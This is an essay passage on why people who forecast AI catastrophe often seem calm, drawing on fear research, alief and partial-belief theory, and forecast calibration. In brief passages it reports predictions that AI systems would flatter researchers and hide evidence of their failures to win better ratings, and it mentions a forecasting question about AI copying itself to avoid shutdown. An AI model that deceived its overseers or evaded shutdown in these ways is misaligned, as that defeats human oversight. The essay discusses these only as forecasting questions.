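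Fear also depends on how soon the danger is expected. Breznitz found in 1971 that people who expected a strong shock in twelve minutes had lower heart rates than people who expected it in three or six. Monat found in 1976 that a longer wait for a shock also meant less sweating and less reported anxiety. In an experiment by Ned Welch, students could earn a dollar by telling a joke to their class the following week. Nine agreed and 49 refused. When the time came, none of those who had refused changed their minds, but six of the nine backed out, even though their jokes were no more likely to fall flat than they had been a week earlier.

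If delaying a shock by a few minutes measurably reduces fear, a delay of a few decades should reduce it much more. This explanation fits Hinton well, since he may wait that long, but it fits Christiano less well, since he has warned about the coming year. A year is still much longer than the delays in a shock experiment, but people commonly dread a court date or an operation that far off.

Evolution may also play a part. Loewenstein and colleagues argue that people easily come to fear snakes, spiders and heights, which threatened their ancestors, but react with little fear to guns, cars, cigarettes and hamburgers, even when they know the danger. An AI system that answers questions on a laptop belongs in the second group. Loewenstein and colleagues suggest that the public's feelings about such risks may lag behind its understanding, and give global warming as an example.

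Suddenness also triggers fear. An unexpected noise frightens people before they know what made it. Whole societies can become frightened of a danger after a few vivid cases, without any sudden change in the risk itself, and lose interest just as abruptly. By contrast, researchers who have watched AI improve for a decade have received most of their bad news gradually.

So many things influence fear that someone defending a calm person's sincerity can always find one that accounts for the calm after the fact. The explanation is useful only if it can also predict who should not be calm. Among people with the same p(doom), those who expect catastrophe within two years should be more distressed than those who expect it in thirty, and those who can describe it in detail should be more distressed than those who can't. If Nora had a detailed and horrible picture of her daughter's death, expected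 it within two years and had only just learned of it, vividness, nearness and suddenness would all predict fear, and her defenders would need another explanation if she were still unmoved.

### Ten years with the same number

Suppose Nora has put the chance of catastrophe at 30 percent for ten years. Even if the thought terrified her at first, nobody would expect her to still be shaking.

The Stoics faced a version of this problem more than two thousand years ago. They held, as Nussbaum does today, that emotions are judgments, so they had to explain how a mourner could stop grieving while still judging that something terrible had happened. They answered that grief requires a "fresh" judgment, and that a judgment could stay fresh long after the loss. Cicero gives the example of Artemisia, a queen who mourned her husband Mausolus for the rest of her life because her judgment was fresh every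 day. Most people's judgments lose this freshness, so they stop grieving even though they still believe that what happened was terrible.

Some philosophers still find this puzzling. Berislav Marušić, writing about his mother's death, asks why grief diminishes when the reason for it, that she is dead, remains the same. Oded Na'aman replies that grief is a process, and that having grieved is part of what makes it appropriate to grieve less. Dan Moller is more troubled. He discusses evidence that many widows and widowers return to their usual mood within months, and asks whether the couples mattered less to each other than they had supposed. He also worries that people who recover so quickly can no longer see how much they have lost.

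None of these philosophers suggests that the widower has stopped believing that his wife is dead. He is therefore almost certain of something dreadful but shows few signs of distress. His case refutes the claim that a person who isn't upset *now* doesn't believe. It also casts doubt on arguments like Ball's, which rely on how someone imagines he would feel if he really believed. Psychologists have found in many studies that people mispredict how they will feel after a breakup, a lost election or a serious diagnosis. A critic who is sure that a p(doom) of 30 percent would ruin his life may well be wrong about how he would feel in the second year of believing it.

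Moller's worries also apply to Nora. If her fear has faded, she may have lost some of her grasp of how bad the outcome would be, even though her estimate of its probability hasn't changed. She would then believe her estimate but still be a poor judge of what to do about the risk.

But the widower's loss recedes into the past, while Nora's catastrophe, if it is coming, gets closer. Suppose that in 2016 she expected it around 2040. Her judgment is now ten years old, which should calm her, but the date is ten years nearer, which should make her more afraid. In Welch's experiment, one week was enough for nearness to have the stronger effect. If Nora's date kept moving, so that catastrophe was always about 25 years off, her fear could fade with nothing to revive it, and a critic might reasonably wonder what she had been expecting all that time.

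Repetition doesn't always dull fear either. In the doctoral thesis *Psychophysiological Correlates of Coping and Cognitive Styles in Children*, Seal repeatedly exposed children to filmed threats. When the threat was a shock to themselves, one measure of arousal returned toward its resting level, but another increased. They found watching harm come to someone else more stressful when they knew it was coming than when it first surprised them. Fear that has faded may also only be dormant. An animal that has learned to ignore a tone it once associated with shocks can become afraid of it again after a single reminder of the shock. If Nora is calm because her fear is dormant, a frightening enough advance in AI should bring it back.

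The widower in the grief comparison grieved before he recovered, so we can ask whether Nora was ever frightened. Some people in the field were, including Bengio and a few of those Carlsmith met. But fading fear can't explain the calm of people who were never afraid. The better explanation for them is that they had nothing to picture.

### When the estimate is 95 percent and the date is close

Soares and Yudkowsky, who are almost certain of catastrophe, are harder to defend than Nora. A critic may accept the experimental evidence that fear does not grow as the probability rises from 1 percent to 99 percent, and still insist that people who expect to die with their families within a couple of decades should feel *some* fear.

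The experiments mostly support the critic here. People who pay $7 to avoid a 1 percent chance of a shock are overreacting to a small danger, whereas the calm forecaster seems to underreact to an enormous one. The studies of insurance don't explain the forecaster's calm either. Sunstein notes that people tend to sort dangers into "safe" and "unsafe" and to treat a sufficiently unlikely one as if it were impossible. He thinks this can be sensible for an individual who faces a risk of one in 500,000. But a 95 percent chance of death is far too large to round down to zero, and a forecaster who treated it as zero would be living as though he believed a different estimate.

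The critic expects only some fear, however, and that is easy to miss. It could mean a bad month in 2015, an occasional sleepless night, or a refusal to think about one's children's future, which is roughly what Hinton describes. It need not be visible in an interview. No experiment shows how much fear a person should feel about a death that is nearly certain, probably years away and impossible to picture, since researchers can't ethically persuade volunteers that they and their families are going to die.

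So the reply explains calm better in someone like Nora, who has a moderate estimate, a distant date and no clear image of the end, than in someone who is almost certain, expects the end soon and can describe it in detail. If someone that certain said he had never been afraid, even when he first became convinced, the facts about fear and probability would not explain why. He might have trained himself to stay composed, his feelings might never have changed to match his conclusions, or he might not believe what he says.

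## The reply that everyone's feelings lag behind their beliefs

People can accept a conclusion for years before it feels real to them, and sometimes it never does. If nearly everyone has this lag, critics can't use it to single out people who predict AI catastrophe. The lag would also explain how a whole field of believers could seem calm, which is hard to explain by individual temperament.

### The glass floor and the closed bridge

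Gendler (2008) introduced the term "alief" in *Alief and Belief* with the example of the glass walkway over the Grand Canyon. She argues that nobody would willingly step onto it if they had any doubt that it would hold. So a visitor who clings to the side believes she is safe, but she also has an alief, which combines the sight of a drop, a feeling of fear and an urge to back away. Gendler puts its content roughly as "Not a safe place to be! Get off!!"

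Appearances and habits trigger aliefs, and knowing better does little to stop them. In one of the psychologist Paul Rozin's experiments, people watched a researcher pour sugar into two bottles. They then labeled one bottle "sucrose, table sugar" and the other "not sodium cyanide, not poison". They were reluctant to drink anything sweetened from the second bottle, although they had seen the same sugar go into both. Someone can hesitate over a drink while fully aware that it is harmless. Gendler argues that people in such cases aren't lying, deceiving themselves, guarding against a small risk or forgetting what they know.

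Nora's case is the reverse of these, since she believes in a danger she doesn't feel. Gendler's account extends to her fairly easily, because an alief depends largely on what is in front of a person. The visitor to the canyon sees a drop, while Nora sees a laptop, a glass of water and an audience, none of which has ever hurt her. Gendler also gives an example from her own life, of habit rather than fear. She had flown to Baltimore without her wallet, and a friend lent her some cash. While explaining to him that she didn't have her wallet, she was rummaging in her bag for it so she could put the cash away.

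The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel describes a closer parallel in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*. Ben, an invented commuter, reads an email saying that the bridge he takes to work will be shut for a month. He realizes at once that he needs another route, but he still drives toward the bridge on each of the next two days. Like Nora, he has sincerely accepted a warning and gone on living by his old expectations.

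Philosophers disagree about whether aliefs are a distinct kind of mental state. Kwong (2012), in *Resisting Aliefs*, argues that ordinary beliefs and desires can explain many of Gendler's cases. Albahari (2014) accepts that aliefs exist but thinks they explain less than Gendler claims. Nora's defenders don't need to settle this, since their reply only requires that mismatches between feelings and beliefs be common.

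The bigger problem with the walkway example is that comparing Nora to the visitor assumes Nora believes her estimate, which her critics deny. The visitor shows that she believes the walkway is safe by walking out over the canyon, so her trembling can't cast doubt on that belief. Nora only answers a question and pours some water, which doesn't show that she believes her estimate. Her defenders need cases in which people clearly believe a danger is real but don't feel afraid.

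### Recruits, patients and a forecaster surprised by his own forecasts

Carlsmith came to trust his gut less after thinking about cases like that of a young man who enlists at the start of a war. If someone had asked him beforehand, he might have said, and meant, that the trenches would be horrible and that he would probably watch some of his friends die. But he was surrounded by flags, crisp uniforms and smiling relatives, and he didn't feel the horror until he was in the trenches. Carlsmith repeats the researcher Katja Grace's point that abstractness is in a person's mind and not in the danger, as with World War II, which was still abstract to people in 1935.

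Another case is death. Everybody knows that they will die, but when a doctor shows a patient her scans and gives an estimate in months, she seems to learn it for the first time. Part of her shock is a response to news, since she now knows roughly when and how. But she may also be reacting emotionally to a fact she had never doubted. This case is better evidence than the story of the recruit, because people write wills and buy life insurance, which shows that they believe they will die. Nobody would accuse the patient of having lied when she said that everyone dies someday.

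Carlsmith's third case is himself. He expected language models to improve quickly and had no theory that predicted they would stall, yet part of him was surprised when he tried the new models of early 2023. Around the same time, he read about an experiment in which 25 AI characters lived in a simulated town and held a Valentine's Day party, and he suddenly felt drawn to the idea that he lives in a simulation himself. A friend had told him months earlier that such simulations were coming, and he had agreed, so the experiment should hardly have changed his mind.

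He also had a nightmare in which a new AI system launched and immediately wrote everyone in the room a personal message that no familiar intelligence could have written. He thought, "it's just like they said." He later noted that "they" were presumably the people who worry about AI, and that he was one of them.

Carlsmith uses these cases to argue that a lack of fear is poor evidence against the *danger*. Nora's defenders go further and use them to argue that it is poor evidence against the *belief*. The patient's case supports that step well. Carlsmith's own surprise supports it less well, because a critic can say he was surprised because he had never quite believed his forecasts. Carlsmith comes close to saying this himself when he describes the feeling as a sign that he had the information all along and that his gut reactions had failed to reflect it.

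Hinton's remark that he hasn't come to terms emotionally with superintelligence fits the same pattern. Elsewhere in that interview (transcript in The Singju Post, 2025), he describes visiting a friend in Sussex two days earlier. He found it "very spooky" when the friend's drone, which cost less than £200, followed him through the woods about two meters behind. The drone was only a gadget, but he could see it, unlike a superintelligence.

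Musk's "deliberate suspension of disbelief" is a weaker example. The Singju Post's transcript attributes the phrase to Hinton, but CNBC's transcript of its 2023 interview with Musk confirms that Musk said it. The interviewer, David Faber, had asked what he tells his children about choosing a career, and Musk was imagining a "benign scenario" in which AI could do everyone's job better. He put that thought out of his mind because it discouraged him, so his feelings hadn't lagged behind it.

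### What Americans think and how much they worry

If feelings generally lag behind beliefs, ordinary people who think AI is dangerous should seem calm too. In June 2023, the research group Rethink Priorities surveyed 2,407 American adults. It estimated that 59 percent of American adults agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and that 68 percent worried at most a little in their daily lives about AI's possible harms. These figures add up to 127 percent, so at least 27 percent must have both agreed with the statement and worried little or not at all.

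The gap was still there two years later. Rethink Priorities' *US public attitudes towards artificial intelligence wave 2* surveyed about 5,600 adults between February and April 2025. On a scale from −3 to +3, people's average agreement that AI poses significant danger was 1.2. But 37 percent said they worried about AI only a little bit, and 19 percent said they didn't worry at all.

More recent polls have found widespread belief in the danger. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) describes a Politico poll of 2,064 adults from mid-September 2026, just after Coxon resigned. The poll found that 63 percent saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI would someday destroy humanity, including 17 percent who thought it almost certain. Later that month, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73 percent were concerned about a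 potential threat to human survival. These figures don't measure daily worry, which had risen between 2023 and 2025 and may have risen again after the warnings of September 2026.

SmarterArticles cites a March 2026 Gallup survey in which AI did not appear among Americans' main worries. But AI wasn't one of the sixteen topics Gallup asked about, so the survey can't show how much people worried about it.

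The Politico figures count against the view that people who expect catastrophe are nearly always distressed. About one American adult in six called the destruction of humanity almost certain, and nothing suggests that one in six is visibly terrified. But a critic can reply that ticking "almost certain" takes only a few seconds, and that many of those people don't believe it either. About half of the respondents thought that the AI leaders who issue warnings genuinely believe them, but the pollsters did not ask whether respondents believed their own answers.

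A critic can also expect feelings to lag less behind beliefs in a researcher than in someone answering a poll. Nora has thought about extinction for years, so her feelings have had much longer to catch up.

### A student whose feelings did catch up

Some people's feelings do catch up with their beliefs. *A note of caution on believing things on a gut level* is a reply to Carlsmith by a university student whom commenters call Nathan. He had long accepted the arguments about AI risk without feeling them, and he was good at acting on beliefs he didn't feel. Then, over a short period, he "realised" on a gut level that he was going to die one day, probably well before he wanted to, and he began to feel his beliefs about AI too.

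He became depressed. He lost much of his motivation to work, thought less clearly, put off his exams and ran his student group badly. He also cared less about helping others and more about saving himself. But he examined his beliefs about AI much more closely, and he thinks his views on AI safety improved somewhat. He judged that the improvement didn't make up for the harm.

Nathan warns against generalizing from his case. He has a history of obsessive rumination, other things were going wrong in his life, and he began to fear his own death and AI at the same time. Still, one commenter knew of other people whose mental health had suffered badly after they took pessimistic views of AI to heart.

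His story counts against the idea that people start to believe in a danger only when they start to feel it. He was already reasoning from his beliefs about AI and acting on them before he became depressed, and it is hard to say what was guiding him if he didn't yet believe in the danger. But he first examined those beliefs closely after he began to feel them. A critic might conclude that people who don't feel a danger tend not to examine their reasons for believing in it.

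### Believing something in part

So far, Nora's defenders have assumed that a belief is separate from the feelings that go with it. Schwitzgebel thinks that feelings are part of believing. He follows the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who held that a skater who believes the ice is dangerously thin will say so and draw conclusions from it, but will also be prone "to skate warily, to shudder, to dwell in imagination on possible disasters". On this view, a belief is a cluster of dispositions to speak, reason, act and feel in certain ways.

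People can have some of these dispositions and lack others. Schwitzgebel compares such a person to his computer, which is stable except when he has just printed something. If someone asks whether it is stable, he can't simply answer yes or no, and should say when it crashes. He thinks Ben is likewise somewhere between believing that the bridge is closed and not believing it. To describe him accurately, we would say what he does at his desk and in his car.

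Nora probably also believes her estimate only in part. She states it without hesitation, defends it and forecasts from it, but she doesn't shudder. This sort of partial belief is different from a middling credence. Someone who fully believes that a coin has a 50 percent chance of landing heads will bet accordingly and won't be surprised by either result. Nora could likewise fully believe that there is a 30 percent chance of catastrophe. Yudkowsky could have a credence of 99.5 percent and still believe only in part, if he reasoned like someone who was nearly certain but didn't have the feelings to match.

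Schwitzgebel does allow for excuses. A skater who knows that the ice is thin may fail to warn others because the sun is in his eyes, and his silence is then no evidence against his belief. Nora's defenders could say that the distance and vagueness of AI catastrophe excuse her calm in the same way. But Schwitzgebel says that excuses must have limits, because otherwise anyone could explain away the evidence against any claim about what a person believes.

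Gendler would disagree with this description of Nora. On her view, people believe what they endorse, would bet on and reason from, and what their behavior as a whole points to. Fear belongs to alief, so a lack of fear does not weaken the belief. Marley-Payne's *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief* argues against a broader family of theories that give priority to speech and conscious judgment. On these theories, people whose behavior conflicts with their words believe what they say.

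Schwitzgebel objects that Gendler separates reason from habit too sharply. When he starts parking in a new lot, he may begin walking toward it after work without thinking, so habits can respond to evidence, while sincere judgments sometimes fail to. He also imagines Juliet, a white professor who argues sincerely that all races are equally intelligent but is surprised whenever a Black student says something clever. Saying that Juliet believes in equality would help someone predict which side she will take in a debate, but it would badly mislead a Black student deciding whether to take her class.

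Someone choosing speakers for a debate can likewise say that Nora believes her estimate, but someone who wants to know whether she lies awake over it needs a different answer. Neither Juliet nor Ben is lying, however, and if sincere people so often fail to feel what they say, Nora's calm is weak evidence that she is lying, though it still supports the milder charge that she doesn't fully believe her estimate.

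That charge now applies to a great many people, since on Schwitzgebel's account most healthy adults may only partly believe that they are going to die. A critic who accepts this can hardly single out Nora for the same failing, and anyone who finds it absurd has a reason to prefer Gendler's account. To justify the charge against AI forecasters in particular, a critic would have to show that they have a wider gap between judgment and feeling than other people do, or a wider gap about AI than about comparable dangers.

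Hinton provides a comparison of the second kind. He told his interviewer he was scared of cyberattacks, which he thinks AI is making easier. Although he considers Canadian banks extremely safe, he has spread his own and his children's money across three of them in case an attack brings one down. He called this one of the few areas where he had radically changed his behavior. So an AI danger that had never harmed him still frightened him and changed his habits, and by Schwitzgebel's standard he believes in it more completely than he believes in a takeover. But he could take precautions with his savings, and no such precaution would protect his children from a superintelligence, so he has less reason to keep a takeover in mind.

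Nathan's case is a difficulty for anyone who treats full belief as a simple goal. Schwitzgebel counts both feelings and conduct as part of believing. Nathan lost some of the conduct when he gained the feelings, so it is not obvious that he believed more completely afterwards.

### Beliefs that depend on the setting

A harsher description of Nora is that she has a different kind of attitude from factual belief. *Religious Credence is not Factual Belief* contrasts factual beliefs with what Van Leeuwen calls religious credences, which tend to lapse outside religious settings. (He doesn't mean probabilities.) According to the paper, factual beliefs also govern people's other attitudes and give way to contrary evidence. People feel morally obliged to live by their religious credences, elaborate on them freely, and let special authorities shape them.

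Some attitudes to AI may fit the second description. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of American liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42 percent in 2023 to 61 percent in September 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45 to 44 percent. This difference suggests that people were not responding only to evidence about AI, although liberals and conservatives follow different news and trust different people, so they may have been responding to different evidence.

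The philosopher Neil Levy argues, against Van Leeuwen, that religious beliefs are factual beliefs. He says ordinary beliefs also guide people in some settings and not in others, so dependence on the setting doesn't show that religious belief is a separate attitude. Ben's belief about the bridge, for example, is plainly factual, and it guides him at his desk but not behind the wheel. If Levy is right, Nora's estimate could be an ordinary belief even though she never thinks of it at the bank.

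But Ben corrects himself when he sees the bridge and remembers the email. Suppose a friend reminds Nora of her 30 percent estimate as she is about to sign a thirty-year mortgage. If she stops to work out whether it makes a difference, then signs anyway because there is a 70 percent chance that she will need somewhere to live, she is treating her estimate as Ben treats the closed bridge. If she laughs and says the number has nothing to do with her house, Van Leeuwen's description fits her better.

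## The reply that beliefs owe predictions, not feelings

The friend who reminds Nora of her estimate at the bank wants to know what she expects to happen over the next thirty years, not whether she feels afraid. Some people think any belief should be tested this way. If they are right, Nora's critics have been wrong to ask her for signs of fear.

*Making Beliefs Pay Rent (in Anticipated Experiences)* (Yudkowsky, 2007) begins with two people arguing over whether a falling tree makes a sound if nobody hears it. One says yes, because the tree makes the air vibrate, and the other says no, because no brain hears anything. Although they disagree about the word "sound", they expect the same things to happen. If they had left a recorder in the forest, both would expect to hear the same crash on it.

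Yudkowsky holds that whether a belief is worth keeping depends on what it leads a person to expect. The belief can be about something nobody can see. Someone who believes that gravity accelerates objects at 9.8 meters per second per second, and that a building is 120 meters tall, will expect a bowling ball dropped from the roof to hit the ground about five seconds later. By contrast, a student who learns that a certain novelist is "retropositional" and that retropositional novels show "alienated resublimation" can pass a quiz on this without expecting anything in particular from the novels. Yudkowsky calls such beliefs "floating" because they connect only to one another, and he thinks the best way to find them is to ask what a belief rules out.

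A p(doom) could easily be a floating belief. Nora's estimate of 30 percent is consistent with both catastrophe and survival, and she could repeat it at conferences for years without expecting anything that a colleague who says 1 percent doesn't also expect.

### The dragon in the garage

In *Belief in Belief* (2007), written the same month, Yudkowsky retells a parable by the astronomer Carl Sagan. A man says there is a dragon in his garage. When visitors ask to see it, he says it is invisible. They offer to listen for its breathing, but he says it makes no noise. They suggest measuring the carbon dioxide, but he says it doesn't breathe. When they propose throwing flour into the air to show its outline, he says flour passes through it.

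Sagan told the story to criticize theories shielded from every test, but Yudkowsky is more interested in the man. The man has an excuse ready for each test, so he must know beforehand how it will turn out, which means some part of him expects an ordinary garage. Yudkowsky explains this as belief in belief, a phrase he takes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. He adds that the man can hardly admit this to himself, perhaps because he is proud of having discovered a dragon. Someone who really believed in the dragon would risk a prediction, and might even agree to give up the belief if the prediction failed.

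This diagnosis doesn't depend on the man's manner. He could tremble as he described the dragon's teeth and still have his excuse about the flour ready. By the same standard, a critic who suspects Nora of belief in belief should ask her what she expects to see and listen for excuses. The result doesn't depend on whether she seems calm or upset.

Some people who warn about AI do sound like the dragon's owner. Carlsmith complains of a tendency to make no confident predictions about what happens before the day everyone drops dead, and then to claim credit for whatever alarming things happen in the meantime. In 2018 he overheard a worried person say, more or less, that observations could make him more concerned but only abstract arguments could comfort him. A commenter on *[SEQ RERUN] Belief in Belief*, a later discussion of Yudkowsky's essay, imagines a man who says that there *will* be a dragon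 in his garage at some point, so people should take the possibility seriously. He doesn't have to explain why flour fails to reveal the dragon, because nobody can test his claim yet.

But some real dangers give little warning. Drivers seldom think a crash is likely until a split second before it happens, and Carlsmith accepts that parts of the danger from AI may be like this. A forecaster who says that things may look fine until very late could be right. She is more suspicious if she counts every alarming event as confirmation and explains away every reassuring one.

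### Predictions that come due before the end

The obvious way to test a forecast is to wait and score it. The Brier score, a common method, squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If humanity survives, Nora's 30 percent will score 0.3² = 0.09, while a colleague's 1 percent will score 0.01² = 0.0001. If humanity dies out, Nora will do better than her colleague, by 0.49 to 0.98, but nobody will be alive to calculate the scores. Whenever someone can score forecasts of extinction, the lowest estimate gets the best score, so the scores can't be used to tell who judged the danger well. People might survive an AI takeover and be able to score forecasts of it, but a single outcome could hardly show whether 30 percent had been a better estimate than 50.

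Nora's estimate therefore has to yield predictions about what will happen before any catastrophe. It helps to split the estimate into the chance that people build AI powerful enough to cause a catastrophe and the chance that such AI does cause one. Forecasters have learned a good deal about the first part since 2022.

That year, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament for 169 people. Some were experts on threats to humanity, and others were "superforecasters", who have excellent records on short-range questions. According to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 1 percent. These figures cover every cause, including nuclear war and pandemics.

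The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports how people did on the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that have since come due. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Experts had given this an 8.6 percent chance, and superforecasters 2.3 percent. Across four tests of AI progress, experts had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6 percent, and superforecasters 9.7 percent.

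Most people went on underestimating AI after that. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with actual progress over the eighteen months to October 2026. Superforecasters and the general public had predicted much slower progress than occurred, AI experts somewhat slower, and the leaders of AI companies slightly faster. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a mathematics problem on the level of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous and very hard questions, in about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of them. Todd had put the chance of AI solving such a problem by the end of 2027 at 7 percent.

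The Forecasting Research Institute found that, across all 38 questions, participants' accuracy had almost nothing to do with how likely they thought extinction was, so Nora cannot argue that the people who worry most about extinction were also the best forecasters. The experts did better on AI but were too hopeful about clean energy. For example, they expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat a simple rule that assumed nothing would change.

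Kokotajlo, who has put the chance of AI doom at 70 percent, has taken more risks with his predictions than most. In 2025 he and his colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over programming and then AI research itself. They predicted many figures for specific dates, including test results, computing power and revenue. In early 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated that progress on these measures had been only about 65 percent as fast as predicted. By October, Todd put the pace at 70 to 90 percent. At least one figure was too low, since the scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning at a rate of about $65 billion a year.

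They have also publicly changed their minds in both directions. During 2025 they moved their dates later. Then Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, listed the evidence that had persuaded them to move the dates earlier again. Kokotajlo's median date for AI that a company would rather keep than its human programmers went from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, admitted that their previous method had "huge weaknesses" and added two other methods. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, used new estimates by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, to calculate that AI was speeding up AI research five months ahead of the original scenario. All of them now think that AI able to replace the best human researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless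 developers deliberately slow down.

Forecasters at FutureSearch studied the models behind *AI 2027* and found the scenario far-fetched, but a year later they wrote that many of its predictions seemed "scarily close" to reality. Even if the scenario had failed completely, publishing it would have shown that Kokotajlo and his colleagues expected something. They made predictions that others could check, and they reported it themselves when events fell short.

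But most of these predictions concern how powerful AI will become, and someone can expect very powerful AI without expecting it to kill anyone. *AI 2027* did include a few predictions closer to the danger. It said that in late 2025 AI systems would often tell researchers what they wanted to hear and, in a few staged demonstrations, would hide evidence of their failures in order to get better ratings. The authors thought most of their predictions of this kind were on pace. A commenter on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* objected that, until something goes badly wrong, nobody can grade the claim that a model is aligned.

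In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried to find better tests of the second part. Its *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)* describes how eleven people who were worried about AI and eleven skeptics spent eight weeks looking for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. The worried group ended with a median estimate of 20 percent for an AI catastrophe by 2100, and the skeptics with 0.12 percent. They hardly disagreed about progress, since both groups gave about a 90 percent chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. One of the most useful questions was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The Institute calculated that even one of the best questions would close only about 5 percent of the gap, or roughly one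 percentage point out of twenty.

Given this result, Nora and a skeptic may expect almost the same things to happen before 2030, so a critic can't fairly call her belief empty just because she and the skeptic make similar predictions for those years. But the critic can reasonably ask what would change her mind.

Suppose Nora answers that there is a 60 percent chance that by the end of 2029 evaluators will catch an AI system copying itself to escape shutdown. If they do, she will raise her p(doom) to 40 percent, and if they don't, she will lower it to 15. Having said this, she can't later claim that she predicted three uneventful years.

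### Carlsmith's 5 percent

Nora's answer also passes a test that critics can apply at once, without waiting for 2029. A consistent forecaster's estimate today must equal the average of the estimates she might hold later, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. For Nora, that is

0.6 × 0.40 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.30.

If she had said that the discovery would raise her estimate to 40 percent but that its absence would leave her at 30, the average would be 36 percent, and she should have said 36. The man Carlsmith overheard in 2018 has this problem in an extreme form. If observations can raise his estimate but never lower it, his current estimate is too low by his own reasoning.

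Carlsmith draws a rule from this: nobody should think there is more than a 1 in *x* chance that their credence will grow *x*-fold. If the present credence is *p* and the chance of reaching *x* times that figure is *q*, those cases alone contribute *q* × *xp* to the average future credence. That average can't be more than *p*, so *q* is at most 1/*x*. Nora should give herself no more than an even chance of ever reaching 60 percent. A skeptic at 0.1 percent should be at least 90 percent sure of never reaching 1 percent, however impressive the next few AI systems are.

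The rule also applies to people who are nearly certain of catastrophe. Yampolskiy's 99.99 percent leaves a 0.01 percent chance of survival, so he should see at most a 1 in 100 chance that he will ever put survival as high as 1 percent. In effect, he predicts that almost nothing he learns will give him much hope. He may be sincere, but the dragon's owner would make a similar prediction about his visitors' tests. It is therefore a good idea to ask Yampolskiy in advance which discoveries would reassure him.

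People can follow the rule and still expect to become more worried. Carlsmith gives an example from Katja Grace, in which someone in a boat thinks there is an 80 percent chance of a waterfall two miles downstream and a 10 percent chance that any waterfall there is big enough to kill her, so her chance of dying is 8 percent. If there is no waterfall, a sign one mile ahead will say so. Most likely she will pass no sign, and her estimate will rise to 10 percent. This is consistent because she also has a 20 percent chance of seeing the sign, which would lower her estimate to zero. Someone who expects powerful AI but thinks it will probably be safe may likewise become more worried as it approaches. But she should expect her estimate to rise modestly, not from 8 percent to 50.

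Carlsmith found that he had been inconsistent himself. In 2021 he wrote a report that put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5 percent. He also put the chance that people would build the advanced, goal-directed systems he was worried about by then at 65 percent. If only such systems could cause the catastrophe, the chance of it once they existed was

0.05 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 0.077.

His estimate therefore implied that he was about 92 percent confident that people would be fine once they shared the world with machines better than they were at science, strategy and persuasion. On reflection, he did not believe this, and he soon more than doubled his estimate of the risk. By his own rule, he should have thought in 2021 that such an increase was less likely than not. He wondered whether new evidence had justified it, and acknowledged that he might simply have been wrong before.

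The figures of 5, 65 and 92 percent are consistent, which anyone can check by dividing 5 by 65, without feeling anything. The division alone therefore didn't reveal a mistake, and a more optimistic person could have accepted all three figures. Carlsmith noticed the mistake because he imagined himself facing such a machine, or billions of them, and expected to be very frightened, "more than 8% scared". He took the fear he expected to feel as a sign of what he would believe, and that belief conflicted with the number he had published.

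Carlsmith knows that fear can mislead. Someone with a phobia of flying can predict that she will think a crash much more likely once she is on the plane, and she shouldn't raise her estimate today to match. He trusts his future self more than that about AI, because his future self will have seen what the systems are like. He also thinks that if he is less frightened than he expected, he should take that as evidence that the danger is smaller.

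Nora can ask herself the same question. If she thinks there is a 90 percent chance that dangerously powerful AI will arrive, her 30 percent estimate of catastrophe implies a one in three chance once it does. If she can imagine facing that AI without alarm, one of those numbers may be wrong, or she may be very calm by nature. A critic will learn more by asking how frightened she expects to be then than by asking why she isn't frightened now, because her present calm may be explained by how distant and vague the danger is.

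### The hot iron

Yudkowsky also took feelings into account. Three months before his essay on rent, he published *Feeling Rational* (2007), which attacks the popular idea that reason opposes emotion. He counts an emotion as rational if it comes from correct beliefs or sound thinking. In his example, he is happy while dreaming that his dead brother is alive, and sad when he wakes. The sadness is the rational feeling because no fact he could learn would show that it was misplaced.

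He holds calm to the same standard, calling it "an emotional state, rather than a privileged default". He illustrates this with an earlier passage of his about a piece of iron approaching someone's face. If the person believes the iron is hot when it is cool, "the Way opposes your fear", and if the person believes it is cool when it is hot, "the Way opposes your calm". The Way is his name for the discipline of thinking rationally.

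Critics could quote that last line against every calm forecaster, including Yudkowsky, but it doesn't quite fit their complaint. The person who is wrongly calm about the iron thinks it is cool, whereas Nora says there is a 30 percent chance that it is hot and still doesn't flinch. Her calm would rest on the same mistake only if she secretly expected the iron to be cool, which is what her critics are trying to prove. But the original passage also includes an instruction to try to feel fully whatever emotion fits the facts, so if the facts are as bad as Nora says, she should feel more than she does.

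Even so, Yudkowsky doesn't think someone who lacks the right feeling must lack the belief. He gives the example of believing that a goblin in your closet ties your shoelaces together. You might be angry with the goblin. A very calm person wouldn't be, but he would still expect to open the closet and find his laces tied. So critics can use *Feeling Rational* to argue that Nora *ought* to be afraid, but not that she doesn't believe her estimate.

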